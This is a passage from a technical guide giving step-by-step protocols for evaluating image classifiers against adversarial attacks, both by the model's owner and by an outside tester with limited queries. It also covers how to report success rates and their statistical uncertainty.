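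3. Run Square Attack separately on every image that the model first classified correctly, with at least 5,000 queries. AutoAttack saves time by giving Square Attack only the images that survived the earlier attacks, but this hides how much the attacks overlap. Add a label-only attack, and use SPSA if the gradients look suspicious.
4. Run transfer attacks from the undefended version of the model, an ordinary convolutional network, an ordinary transformer, and both slightly and strongly robust models. Start with I-FGSM and momentum-based DI-FGSM, and add TI-FGSM or PI-FGSM if the system cleans its inputs.
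5. Double the iterations or queries until accuracy stops falling. For Square Attack, also try new random starts.
6. Examine every image on which only a black-box attack succeeded. If there are more than a few, improve the white-box attack and repeat the test.
7. Report accuracy under each attack and the worst case for each image, at every budget. Include the settings, surrogates, number of restarts and any tests that hadn't levelled off.

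If the service will mainly face transfer attacks, the owner should also report the worst case over the transfer attacks alone. Both figures are useful if the report states which attacker each one describes.

### A protocol for an outside tester

A tester without the weights can show that a service is vulnerable but can't establish that it is robust. Queries are also limited, so the cheapest attacks should come first:

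1. Agree on a total query limit with the service's owner. Submit each unaltered image several times to find ordinary errors and changing answers, and define which labels count as correct.
2. Submit copies with random noise at the same ε as the planned attacks. This shows how many errors come from noise alone.
3. Choose surrogates on a small pilot set, say 50 images, using ordinary and robust models of more than one architecture. Then run the best few on new images, because results on the pilot set will favour whichever surrogates happened to do well there.
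4. Run a query attack on the images that survive. Use Square Attack if the service returns suitable scores and a decision-based attack if it returns only labels. Start some searches from the original image and others from the failed transfer image, since a poor surrogate can make the second start useless.
5. Fix the stopping rules in advance. Stop when the service returns a wrong label and repeats it on resubmission, or when the search reaches its limit, such as 1,000 queries per image. Count the queries spent on failures too.
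6. Report the date, the model version if known, ε, the surrogates, and success after 1, 100 and 1,000 queries. Give the results for random noise alongside those for the attacks.

The tester should also report the uncertainty due to the number of images. If an attack fools the service on 80 of 200 randomly chosen images, its success rate on similar images is probably between 33% and 47%. If it fails on all 100 images in a test, its true success rate could still be about 3%, and a different attack might do much better.
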